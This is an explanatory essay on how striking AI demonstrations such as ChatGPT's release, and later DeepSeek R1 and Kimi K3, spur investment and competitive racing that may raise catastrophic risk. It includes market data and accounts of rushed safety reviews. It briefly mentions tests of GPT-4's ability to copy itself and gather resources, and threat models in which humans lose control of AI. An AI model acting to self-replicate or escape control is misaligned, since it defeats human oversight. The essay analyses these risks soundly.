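# How Impressive AI Capabilities Drive Investment and Racing, and Whether This Raises Catastrophic Risk

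## How a harmless capability could still raise catastrophic risk

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can raise the risk of a catastrophe even if it could not cause one itself. People who see what the system can do may invest more in AI, found new companies, or urge a government to outpace its rivals. The resulting competition may produce dangerous systems sooner and with less attention to safety. The best-known case is ChatGPT, the chatbot the American company OpenAI released in November 2022.

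ChatGPT could answer questions, draft essays and find mistakes in computer code. It was poorly suited to causing mass harm, and so was its stronger successor, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes tests of the model for dangerous abilities. Outside experts found that GPT-4 could explain some flaws in short pieces of software but did badly at writing attacks that exploit them. Its answers about unconventional weapons were often too vague to use, or contained errors that could have delayed an attacker. In preliminary tests, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, found early versions ineffective at copying themselves and gathering resources without human help.

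Some researchers nonetheless think ChatGPT's release made a catastrophe more likely, because of how others reacted to it rather than what the chatbot itself could do. Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, co-wrote *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 paper from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. According to the news site The Decoder, the paper criticised the hype around ChatGPT and the "race to the bottom" in AI safety that the release may have triggered. In the comments on Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that ChatGPT had sparked an arms race between Google and Microsoft, and worried that it would draw in more competitors.

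### The terms of the argument

*Catastrophic risk* from AI is the chance that AI leads to harm too large for societies to readily absorb, such as a pandemic that someone engineers with an AI system's help. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or comparable damage to things like democratic institutions. The financial threshold is much lower than the death threshold, since a single hurricane can exceed it. Arguments about racing mostly concern the most severe outcomes, in which very many people die or humanity loses control of its AI systems.

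A *salient capability* is an AI ability that impresses investors, rivals, governments or the public, whether or not it is new or dangerous. For example, a chatbot's ability to write a passable sonnet in five seconds is salient, while a slight improvement on a specialist chemistry test probably is not, even if the chemistry matters more for safety.

A capability's *direct* effect on risk comes from what the system can do. For example, the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic judged the cybersecurity abilities of its model Claude Mythos Preview too advanced for general release, and gave access only to selected partners so that defenders could prepare. A capability's *indirect* effect comes from how people react to it, and ChatGPT is accused of raising risk in this way. One system can have both effects, since a government that sees a model break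 into computers may decide it needs such a model too.

*Race dynamics* means competition in which each developer or state speeds up, or spends less on safety, for fear of falling behind. For example, a company might cut three months of testing to three weeks because a rival is about to launch. A race does not kill anyone by itself. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) classes race dynamics as a "risk amplifier", meaning that they make other failures more likely whatever the capability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly treats competitive pressure as something that often works through other mechanisms and is seldom a separate starting point for disaster.

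Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts anonymously, over three rounds in late 2025, about 24 risks from AI in the next five years. Competition and dangerous capabilities tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5. Assuming no new safeguards, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 16.6% for competition and 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. These figures are averages of opinion, and the two categories overlap because a race causes harm through unsafe systems.

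*Timelines* are estimates of how long it will be until AI reaches a given level, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would be able to outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. They add that many now expect AGI within a decade. Researchers who worry that an event "shortened timelines" normally mean that it made AGI arrive sooner. But a striking demonstration can also convince people that AGI is close without changing when it will arrive.

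A *frontier developer* is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. For its 2023 AI summit, the UK government similarly defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones, and gave the models behind ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard as examples. A start-up that sells a legal assistant built on one of those models is not a frontier developer, even if it raises a lot of money.

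Finally, an *overhang* is a gap between what developers could already build, or observers could already recognise, and what they have so far. Such gaps may later close abruptly. Christiano worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. He argues that if researchers had avoided RLHF to keep AI less useful, people would have underestimated AI for longer. Progress would then, in his view, have been slower for a while, but faster and more sudden once people noticed their mistake.

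### From demonstration to danger

The causal chain starts when people outside a laboratory see a capability and revise their beliefs. Investors conclude that AI products will sell. Executives at rival companies conclude that the method works and that they may lose customers. Engineers decide it is time to start their own companies, and officials decide the technology will matter for national power. As they act on these beliefs, more competitors with more money pursue the same goal, and each has more reason to fear coming second. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, described the result among AI companies in 2023 as "toxic competition".

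Competition of this sort can speed up AI development, since investment pays for computing power and researchers. It can also increase the number of frontier developers. Each one trains, guards and releases its own models, which creates more chances for an accident or a theft, and one careless organisation may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

The loss of care is less obvious, because it can happen even if no company cuts its safety budget. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that much safety research needs the models themselves. Researchers test a system for dangerous behaviour, or try out ways of overseeing it, and they need to finish before a more capable system replaces it. A race shortens the time AI spends at each level of capability. It also draws people, and AI systems that can do research, away from safety and towards making the next model more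 capable.

When states compete, the risks go beyond poor testing. Rendall and colleagues argue that in a race between the United States and China, each country could be overtaken, war would become more likely and, most seriously, humans would risk losing control over AI.

Any step between an impressive capability and higher catastrophic risk can fail. Investors may already have expected the capability, or may fund applications that don't advance the frontier. A new developer may be more careful than existing ones. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that competition does not always reduce safety, because legal liability, coordination between companies and the commercial value of reliable systems all encourage it. Economists have begun to model the question. UChicago Harris (2026) describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which firms race to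 develop AGI under existential risk.

The same demonstration could also have the opposite effect, because voters and regulators can see a chatbot as well as investors can. One commenter on Christiano's post suggested that ChatGPT and the image generators of 2022 would alarm ordinary people, making them readier to support regulation and take AGI more seriously. The commenter also thought that large companies might welcome rules that smaller competitors would struggle to afford. Habryka instead expected regulation to become much harder with both Microsoft and Google committed to AI. Both effects could be real at once, and determining which is larger would take evidence beyond this chain of reasoning.

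Safety researchers respond to new capabilities too. Christiano expects the great majority of effective safety work to come when people can study systems that are close to being dangerous, because only such systems will show the failures that matter. The survey by Saeri and colleagues gives some support to the idea that protective action could substantially reduce the risk from racing. When the experts assumed pragmatic mitigations, their estimated chance of catastrophe from competition no longer exceeded 10%, although their estimate for dangerous capabilities still did.

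### Adding up the effects

A simple sum keeps the two branches in view together:

change in risk = effect of earlier arrival + effect of more developers + effect of less safety per developer − effect of the protective response

This sum helps show which terms a given argument is about, though nobody has measured those terms with any precision. For example, before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI asked forecasters to help it estimate *acceleration risk*, which covers racing that leads to lower safety standards, the spread of bad norms and shorter timelines. In the sum, shorter timelines fall under earlier arrival, while standards and norms fall under safety per developer. OpenAI's definition doesn't separately include the number of developers, one of Habryka's main worries, or the protective response.

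Each term is a counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the event. In ChatGPT's case, Christiano thought that public understanding of language models lagged well behind reality and would have caught up anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. GPT-4 was released three and a half months after ChatGPT. If Christiano is right, ChatGPT's release caused only the effects of the public catching up a few months early, not the whole AI boom.

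It is also uncertain whether early investment raises or lowers risk. Christiano argues that if spending grows slowly now, it can grow faster later because it starts from a lower base. On this view, it is significantly better if the first AI systems able to transform society cost $10 billion to train than if they cost $1 billion, since a company already spending $10 billion cannot easily spend ten times more. Early investment would bring these systems sooner, but slower growth later would regain some of the lost time when it is most useful. The argument depends on real limits to spending, so it is weaker if investors keep funding tenfold increases.

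The terms also do not simply add. If three developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3.0%. Doubling the number of developers to six raises it to 5.9%. If there are still three developers but each becomes more careless, with a 1.5% chance, it rises to 4.4%. Making both changes raises it to 8.7%, an increase of 5.7 percentage points, whereas the increases from each change alone total only 4.3 points. The other 1.4 points arise because the added developers are more careless too. These figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the individual chances are small, so adding separate estimates of each effect will tend to understate the combined increase in risk.

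### Capability, product and belief

People often call ChatGPT a breakthrough without distinguishing between a new capability, a new product and a change in what people believe. A capability is new if no earlier system had it. A new product may make an old capability usable by more people. Beliefs can change without a new capability or product, as when a company publishes test results for a model it trained months before.

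Most of the evidence suggests that ChatGPT was closer to a new product than to a new capability. OpenAI's launch announcement (2022) said that ChatGPT was fine-tuned, or trained further for a particular use, from a GPT-3.5 series model that had finished training in early 2022. John Schulman, one of its developers, told MIT Technology Review for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023) that standard benchmarks showed little difference in raw capability between ChatGPT and its predecessors, but that ChatGPT was "more accessible and usable". His colleague Liam Fedus added that the conversational data used in training had made a big difference. Christiano's explanation puts more weight on what people believed. In his account, OpenAI showed a large public how far language models had already come by training the system to talk to ordinary users and making it easy to try.

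Habryka disagreed about the capability, arguing that RLHF had removed an obstacle that kept chatbots from being sold at all. Habryka cited Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft put into Bing in early 2023, which behaved badly enough to look commercially hopeless. Habryka thought Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, but others in the discussion replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it poorly. That leaves the comparison weak, although it still shows that a capability is hard to separate from a product when a system has to be reliable for anyone to use it.

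The effect of withholding ChatGPT would have depended on what was new about it. If it was a new capability, withholding it would have delayed that capability until another developer found it. If it was a product, any rival with a comparable model could have built one. If its release mainly changed what people believed about AI, withholding it would have left investors and regulators unaware of what models could already do, and they would have found out later and perhaps more suddenly.

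Anyone who decides which AI abilities to develop or show first has to weigh these possibilities separately from testing for dangerous abilities. A test that shows a model is useless to a terrorist doesn't measure whether the model will bring five new companies to the frontier. Safety researchers face the same difficulty when their work makes AI more useful, as RLHF did. Christiano rejects holding back such work to slow AI down. He compares doing so to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes will hurt more and the public will resist new ones.

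## What happened when ChatGPT was released

By the time ChatGPT appeared, programmers had been working with its predecessors for about two years. In 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a large language model, which is a system trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers could use it in their own software through an application programming interface (API). InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions, came out in January 2022, and GPT-3.5 models followed that year. MIT Technology Review pointed out that OpenAI pitched none of these models to the public. GPT-3 got plenty of press coverage, but Thompson (2022) reports in *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT* that it took about two years to gain a million subscribed users.

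On 28 November 2022, OpenAI announced text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model for developers that wrote better long passages and handled more complex instructions than models built on GPT-3. A news article about it was headlined *While anticipation builds for GPT-4, OpenAI quietly releases GPT-3.5*. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

### A research preview

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November as a free "research preview". It wanted the public to find the model's faults, and ran a contest for feedback with prizes of up to $500 in API credits. According to Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, which marked the third anniversary, OpenAI told staff not to call the release a product launch. Some employees worried that they were rushing out unfinished work, but Sam Altman, the chief executive, went ahead, partly to see how ordinary people would use the chatbot and partly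 in the hope of beating a competitor to market. Altman already thought he was in a race, which the release may have intensified.

Few people at OpenAI expected a large audience. Willison (2023) quotes an account in which many employees, including some in safety roles, did not realise that ChatGPT had launched. Others bet on how many people would try it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president announced a million users within five days.

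*OpenAI's ChatGPT could start a search engine revolution* (Carpenter, 2022) reported that by 5 December OpenAI had stopped accepting new sign-ups because it could not keep up with demand. The investment bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 57 million users by the end of December, according to ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023). For January, UBS estimated 100 million monthly users and about 13 million daily visitors on average. *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023) noted that TikTok had taken about nine months to reach 100 million users and Instagram two and a half years. UBS used web-traffic data from the analytics firm Similarweb, so its figures are outside estimates, not OpenAI's own counts. Even if they were too high by half, ChatGPT would have grown far more than OpenAI had planned for.

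### Google and Microsoft respond

About a week after ChatGPT's release, Google held a company-wide meeting. One of the most popular questions from employees was whether Google had missed an opportunity, given that it had had its own chatbot, LaMDA, "for a while", according to a CNBC article republished by Newsio (2022). Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, answered that Google had similar capabilities but more to lose, because people rely on its answers. Dean said the technology was not ready for a broad rollout. He explained that when models are unsure of something, they may give a false answer, such as that elephants lay the largest eggs.

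Before the end of December, Google's management had declared a "code red". Grant and Metz reported, based on a memo and an audio recording obtained by The New York Times, that Pichai had upended the work of many groups to respond to ChatGPT. Google moved staff from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to help develop and release AI products before a conference in May. ChatGPT threatened Google's advertising business, which brought in more than 80% of its revenue. Google sells ads largely alongside search results, and someone who gets a complete answer from a chatbot has little reason to click on one.

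Microsoft, by contrast, already had a stake in ChatGPT's success. It had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and OpenAI trained ChatGPT on Microsoft's Azure cloud. In January 2023 Microsoft announced a further multibillion-dollar investment. On 7 February, according to KubeDojo's *The Product Shock*, it presented new versions of its Bing search engine and Edge browser with AI built in.

Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, a day earlier, on 6 February, 68 days after ChatGPT's release (Pichai, 2023, *An important next step on our AI journey*). The week before, Pichai had promised investors on an earnings call that the public would get Google's latest AI "very soon" (Bove, 2023, *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*). Bard ran on LaMDA. Selected testers could use it at once, and Pichai promised wider access within weeks. Google opened it to the public in March.

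Both products soon embarrassed their makers. Bard got a fact about the James Webb Space Telescope wrong in its first demonstration, according to *Chatbots Got Big—and Their Ethical Red Flags Got Bigger*, a magazine article from that month. Bing's chatbot, known as "Sydney", behaved badly, which Habryka took as a sign of how much RLHF mattered. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review that a single false answer from Google or Microsoft had become a big issue because people expect a search engine to be right.

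The mistakes did not slow Google down. Victor reported in *Google's 'Wartime' Urgency to Chase ChatGPT Shakes Up Culture* that managers told the Bard team to work at "Bard speed". Legal reviews of new features could start and finish in a day, and the team could prepare a feature in a week that might once have taken a quarter. In December 2025, Axios (2025) reported that Altman had declared a "code red" of his own to get OpenAI's staff to improve ChatGPT, partly because of pressure from Google.

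### Why people noticed this product

OpenAI's staff struggled to explain ChatGPT's popularity. "We don't know", said Jan Leike, who led the company's work on making AI do what its users want. Agarwal suggested that people who work on these models all day forget how surprising they are to everyone else. If so, developers may be bad at predicting which of their systems will attract public attention, even when they know exactly what those systems can do.

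In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano gave three reasons for the reaction to ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained it to converse directly with users, whereas it had designed its earlier models for developers. ChatGPT was also much easier to access, since anyone with a web browser could try it. Finally, people had not appreciated how far language models had come since GPT-3, or even how good GPT-3 was. Christiano thought the first two together made the chatbot go viral.

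Researchers outside OpenAI also stressed access. In a February interview with the University of Colorado Boulder (2023), Peter Foltz said that none of these models were especially new. In the 1990s, he had helped build software that graded student essays about as well as a professor could. He thought ChatGPT stood out because it was one of the first such tools that people everywhere could see and play with. John Schulman, one of its developers, remembered Twitter filling up with ChatGPT screenshots in the days after release. Users could show friends what ChatGPT had written without explaining how it worked, which was harder with a model that came as a component for software.

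### A near-experiment

The two launches that week differed greatly in visibility but little in capability, so comparing them helps separate the effects of each. OpenAI built text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT from the same GPT-3.5 series and trained both with RLHF. Leike said that ChatGPT was "not a fundamentally more capable model" than its predecessors, and that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. Yet text-davinci-003 mainly interested developers, while ChatGPT had a million users by its fifth day, and Google was reassigning staff in response within a month. If capability alone had been enough to alarm Google, it should have reacted earlier in 2022.

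Capability did change a little. The added conversational data helped, and Schulman said that ChatGPT was better at inferring what users wanted. OpenAI's launch post compared InstructGPT's and ChatGPT's replies to a question about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. InstructGPT described how excited Columbus was to be there, while ChatGPT pointed out that he died in 1506. OpenAI chose the example, so it may overstate the improvement, but many users would reasonably have counted the difference as a new ability even if scores on standard tests barely moved.

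Text-davinci-003 was also available to developers for only two days before ChatGPT took over the news, so nobody can know how much attention it would have attracted by itself. InstructGPT was available for ten months before ChatGPT, so it is a better guide to how much attention a model on an API gets, but its abilities were further from ChatGPT's.

The comparison also cannot separate Christiano's first two reasons, because OpenAI introduced the conversational format and the free public website together. Google's LaMDA was also conversational, and Grant and Metz thought it could rival ChatGPT. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn't Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* explained that from August 2022 Google let members of the public try LaMDA, but only in structured scenarios inside an app called AI Test Kitchen. LaMDA became famous that summer because a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, claimed it was sentient,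 not because millions of people were using it. A conversational format without open access therefore seems not to have been enough, although outsiders had no good way to check whether LaMDA was as useful as ChatGPT.

The comparison also can't settle whether RLHF made chatbots sellable, as Habryka believed, because both GPT-3.5 models had it. An older model, text-davinci-002, is more informative. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* explained that OpenAI had trained this model to imitate human-written demonstrations and highly rated samples, and had used RLHF for its successor. Christiano had seen side-by-side tests that suggested the successor was a real but modest improvement. He expected that a ChatGPT trained only to imitate good dialogues would have had a very similar effect on the world. Habryka doubted this, and OpenAI never released such a version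 for comparison.

### Whether the release made rivals less careful

In *Decoding Intentions* (October 2023), Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner judged the release harshly. The paper is about costly signals, which CSET defines as statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if the sender does not follow through. *Decoding Intentions* treated GPT-4's system card, OpenAI's long account of the model's risks, as a signal that the company took safety seriously, but concluded that it had not worked well as a signal because ChatGPT's release had overshadowed it.

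"Decoding Intentions" argued that ChatGPT's release created a sense of urgency inside large technology companies, and that competitors then tried to speed up or get around their own safety and ethics reviews. Google, for example, set up a "green lane" to get products through review faster. The paper described this as "strikingly similar" to the race to the bottom that OpenAI said it wanted to avoid. It contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, which had held back its own chatbot, Claude.

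A faster review is not necessarily worse, since a company can assign more reviewers or drop steps that never caught anything. Moving Trust and Safety staff onto new products might even have made those products safer. Google's own statements are better evidence that it became less cautious. In December, Dean had said that the technology was not good enough for a broad rollout and that accuracy was especially important in anything like search. In February, Google announced a chatbot whose first demonstration contained a factual error. LaMDA may have improved in those two months, but it seems more likely that Google had decided to accept a risk it had refused in December.

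OpenAI defends the release as part of a policy it calls iterative deployment, in which it releases increasingly capable systems, watches how people use them, and applies what it learns to the next one. In the launch post, it credited its experience with GPT-3 and Codex, its programming model, for some of ChatGPT's safety measures. Leike argued that it is very hard to foresee a system's real safety problems before people start using it. The team collected users' jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, and added them to the data for training and testing later versions. Agarwal said that ChatGPT's popularity had made known problems urgent.

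Before the launch, OpenAI employees and outside groups also tried to make the model misbehave, and a group of trusted users had early access. GPT-3.5 was already in use, and in limited tests ChatGPT seemed a bit more factual and safer than other models, so the team decided it was fine to release. This was a reasonable judgement about ChatGPT's direct effect on risk. But a model can set off a code red at Google even if it is no more dangerous than those already available. None of the four developers who described the decision to MIT Technology Review mentioned considering how rivals would react.

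Iterative deployment is also supposed to let society adjust gradually. OpenAI had been releasing models in steps since 2020, but mostly to programmers, who kept up while nearly everyone else fell behind. After ChatGPT's release, the public caught up in about two months. Releasing a chatbot based on GPT-3 in 2021 might have spread the surprise over a longer period, but it could also have started the competition a year earlier.

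### What might have happened anyway

Google and Microsoft clearly moved fast. There is direct evidence that ChatGPT's release was the cause at Google, because the reporters who described the company's reorganisation had a memo and a recording. The evidence is weaker for Microsoft. Microsoft later confirmed that its Bing chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished training in August 2022. Microsoft could well have put that model into Bing in 2023 even if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT.

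Google had plans as well. At the December meeting, Pichai said that the company had "a lot" in store for 2023, and Dean said that Google was "absolutely looking to get these things out into real products". They were speaking to employees who feared the company had fallen behind, so they had reason to make its plans sound advanced. But Google had been working on chatbots for several years, and it opened AI Test Kitchen three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

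Christiano and Habryka disagreed about how to interpret such a sequence of events. Christiano tends to think that underlying conditions matter most in the history of a technology, and that Habryka gives chance a larger role. He accepted that one could reasonably call the release "a really destructive decision", but objected to crediting it with investment that had many other causes. These included Google's early choice not to build ever larger language models, Microsoft's willingness to fund OpenAI, and the unexpected success of the transformer, the design on which these models are built. Giving each cause full credit for the boom would count the same investment several times. Estimating ChatGPT's share would require knowing when Google would have released a chatbot if OpenAI had kept its models on the API. The most precise date Pichai had given Google's staff was 2023.

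## How investors respond to a striking demonstration

A striking demonstration can help developers raise the money to train larger models. Investors first increase their estimates of future AI revenue. They then bid up the shares of companies they expect to benefit and put more into start-ups. The companies buy chips, build data centres and hire researchers, and frontier developers use some of the new chips to train larger models.

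Higher valuations help some companies more directly than others. OpenAI and Anthropic have raised much of their money by selling new shares, so a higher valuation gets them more cash for the same stake. Microsoft has paid for data centres largely out of profits and receives no cash when its share price rises, although a rising price may persuade its executives that shareholders will tolerate the expense.

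### The two weeks after ChatGPT's release

The cleanest evidence that ChatGPT changed investors' minds comes from the stock market. In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024) compared American companies by how much of their employees' work ChatGPT could speed up. They took 19,265 tasks from a database of occupations and had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, score each one. A task scored 1 if ChatGPT would at least halve the time it took, 0.5 if that would require extra software built on such models, and 0 otherwise. They averaged these scores over each occupation, and then over each company's workforce, to get an exposure figure for 2,518 listed companies, which was high for IBM and low for Starbucks.

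The researchers sorted the companies into five groups and calculated what an investor would have earned by buying the most exposed group and betting against the least exposed. From 30 November to 14 December 2022, this portfolio gained 0.44% a day after adjusting for overall market movements, or almost 5% over eleven trading days. The two groups' returns had not been diverging before ChatGPT's release, and the gap did not close in the three months afterwards.

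The gap was about as large when the researchers compared companies within the same industry, or left out the technology and professional services sectors, so it was not just a rally in technology shares. Companies that sold AI-related products also tended to gain, but that was a separate effect. Eisfeldt and colleagues think investors mainly expected exposed companies to save on labour. Employers did later cut job postings more in the occupations that ChatGPT could help with most.

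Slow-moving causes are unlikely to explain a gap that appeared in such a short window. But the study is mostly about companies that might use AI, and a higher share price for IBM doesn't give OpenAI money for chips. Because the study compares companies with each other, it also can't show whether ChatGPT raised the stock market as a whole. It bears on AI investment indirectly, because if investors thought AI would save thousands of companies money, they had reason to expect those companies to pay for it.

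Individual companies had larger gains, but these are weaker evidence. UCLA Anderson Review reported that Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, had gained 150% since ChatGPT's release, and Meta 142%. But Meta was recovering from a long slump and would probably have regained some of its value without ChatGPT.

### Spending on chips and data centres

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It has also estimated that the total stock of AI computing power, including chips sold earlier, has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

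Spending grew more slowly than computing power, because newer chips do more per dollar. Nvidia's data centre revenue was $15.0 billion in the financial year ending in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. Epoch AI records $47.5 billion for the following year and $115.3 billion for the year after.

The large cloud companies bought many of these chips. Their capital spending, which goes on long-lived assets such as data centres, had quadrupled since GPT-4 came out, according to a February 2026 headline in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) cites plans by the four largest American cloud providers to spend about $325 billion in 2025, and forecasts of more than $500 billion for 2026. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) projected that all companies' spending on AI chips and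 data centres would run at an annual rate close to $1 trillion during 2026, equivalent to about 3% of the US economy.

Investors' beliefs may matter more from now on. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected on its *AI data centers* page that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. A company that spends more than its operations bring in has to borrow, sell shares or draw on its savings to keep building, so a loss of investor confidence could slow it sooner than it could have in 2023.

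Competition also gives developers a reason to keep spending after the initial excitement fades. Zhang and colleagues tracked model versions on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between AI models by changing a line of text. A frontier model's share of OpenRouter revenue halved within twelve weeks, and newer models from rival companies took about four fifths of the share it lost. OpenRouter's customers can switch unusually easily, so the decline is probably slower among large companies with long contracts. But a developer that paused for a year would still be left with an outdated product. One demonstration could therefore lead to years of investment, even without a second one.

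### Where the money goes instead

Much of the money and effort that follows a demonstration goes into building applications rather than training frontier models. *Sea Change in Software Development* (Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards, 2023) examined projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and found a surge in applications related to ChatGPT, including bots, assistants and plugins. Individuals led much of this work. Someone who builds a customer-service bot does not train a larger model, but if the bot runs on OpenAI's API, its owner pays OpenAI for every use. OpenAI can spend that revenue on training, so these applications can still contribute to frontier capabilities, though less than direct investment in training would.

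Many AI chips are used for things other than training frontier models. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier labs at Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Other companies ran smaller language models or generated images and video, and Meta used many of its chips to choose what people see on Instagram. Frontier developers also need computing power to answer customers' questions, which leaves less for training.

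Investment can also push up prices when suppliers can't keep up with demand. The hourly cost of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. An investor who pays 30% more for the same chip spends more without adding any computing power.

Still, much of the money reached frontier developers. OpenAI's data centre capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

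### Venture funding and misleading totals

Totals for venture capital, the money investors put into young companies, are easy to misread. Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?*, broke down figures from OECD.AI, a policy observatory run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The table shows how much investors in European countries put into AI start-ups, in billions of dollars.

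| Investors counted | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All European countries in the data | 41.1 | 23.7 | 62.0 |
| The same, without the United Kingdom | 18.2 | 13.2 | 18.7 |
| EU member states | 14.8 | 10.6 | 13.8 |

In the first row, funding was about 50% higher in 2025 than in 2021, but British investment in IT infrastructure alone made up about 54% of the 2025 total. Without the United Kingdom, funding rose only 3%, and among EU members it fell. OECD.AI also publishes its own EU total, which for 2025 is about 2.8 times the sum of the member states' figures. Bertamini and colleagues could not explain the difference.

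The choice of starting year matters just as much. Funding in 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, was below its 2021 level in every row. Interest rates were close to zero in 2021 and money for start-ups of all kinds was plentiful, so the comparison starts from a high baseline and doesn't show that ChatGPT put investors off.

Very large deals account for about 73% of the value of AI investment worldwide, according to OECD figures that Bertamini and colleagues cite. A record total may therefore reflect a few decisions about a few companies, while the typical start-up finds it no easier to raise money. If anything, this concentration makes the boom more relevant to catastrophic risk, because a frontier training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars and small deals can't pay for one.

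OECD.AI's hiring index measures the growth of AI-related hiring relative to the growth of all hiring, so it rises if AI-related hiring stays flat while other hiring falls. In the median European country, the index was negative in 2022 and 2023, then turned sharply positive in 2024. That could be a delayed response to ChatGPT, but OECD.AI doesn't publish the underlying counts needed to tell how much of the rise came from new AI jobs.

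### When a cheap model frightens investors

An impressive model can also make investors want to spend less. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) that reasons through problems step by step. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science, but cost $2.19 per million output tokens (short chunks of text), compared with $60 for o1-preview. DeepSeek also reported spending under $6 million to train the underlying model, excluding earlier research, although analysts later doubted its figures.

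*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares the market's reaction to R1 with its reaction to Kimi K3, a much larger model that another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released in July 2026. The American stock market as a whole fell by almost the same amount each time, but different companies' shares fell the most.

| Change in price | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
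|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large American companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 (mostly technology) | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese AI developer) | not available | −35.1% |
| MiniMax (Chinese AI developer) | not available | −17.1% |

Taboga's explanation is that investors learned different things from the two models. R1 suggested that developers might need far fewer chips than investors had assumed, which was bad news for Nvidia. Kimi K3 was also close to the frontier, but Moonshot priced it much like other frontier models, so it gave investors little reason to expect lower chip sales. It did, however, add a strong competitor for companies such as Zhipu.

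These are raw price changes, and other news moved shares in the same days. Both periods were during earnings seasons, and in July 2026 the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again while investors were already rethinking the value of chip companies. Taboga does not treat the falls as estimates of either model's effect. The timing in January nonetheless suggests that, as with GPT-3.5, the capability was available before most people who might react to it had noticed. R1 had been public for four days before shares began to drop, and they fell only after outside analyses and figures on its popularity had circulated.

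Chip sales kept growing. Nvidia's revenue was $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 and $82 billion in the same quarter a year later. To see how cheaper AI could lead to more spending on chips, it helps to split the demand for computing power into two parts:

computing power needed = computing power per task × number of tasks

R1 appeared to cut the computing power needed for each task, and investors could see that at once. The number of tasks takes months to grow, as people find uses for AI that were too expensive before. If each task needs a tenth of the computing power, total demand for computing power stays below its earlier level until people run ten times as many tasks, and exceeds it after that. Economists call it the Jevons paradox when using a resource more efficiently increases the total amount consumed.

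AI use grew enormously. OpenRouter's weekly volume rose from about 0.53 trillion tokens when R1 came out to 58 trillion in July 2026, roughly 110 times as many. Some of that growth could reflect OpenRouter's own popularity, but Zhang and colleagues found that its volume had grown no faster than the number of tokens Google reports processing across its products. Models that reason at length or work as agents also use more tokens per task, which cancels part of the saving. Moonshot ran short of computing power within days of releasing Kimi K3 and had to temporarily stop accepting new subscribers.

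This shows that a fall in Nvidia's share price is a poor guide to whether a demonstration will slow AI down. It doesn't prove that R1 increased chip sales, because the big cloud companies were already expanding and might have bought even more chips if AI had stayed expensive to run.

### ChatGPT's share of the boom

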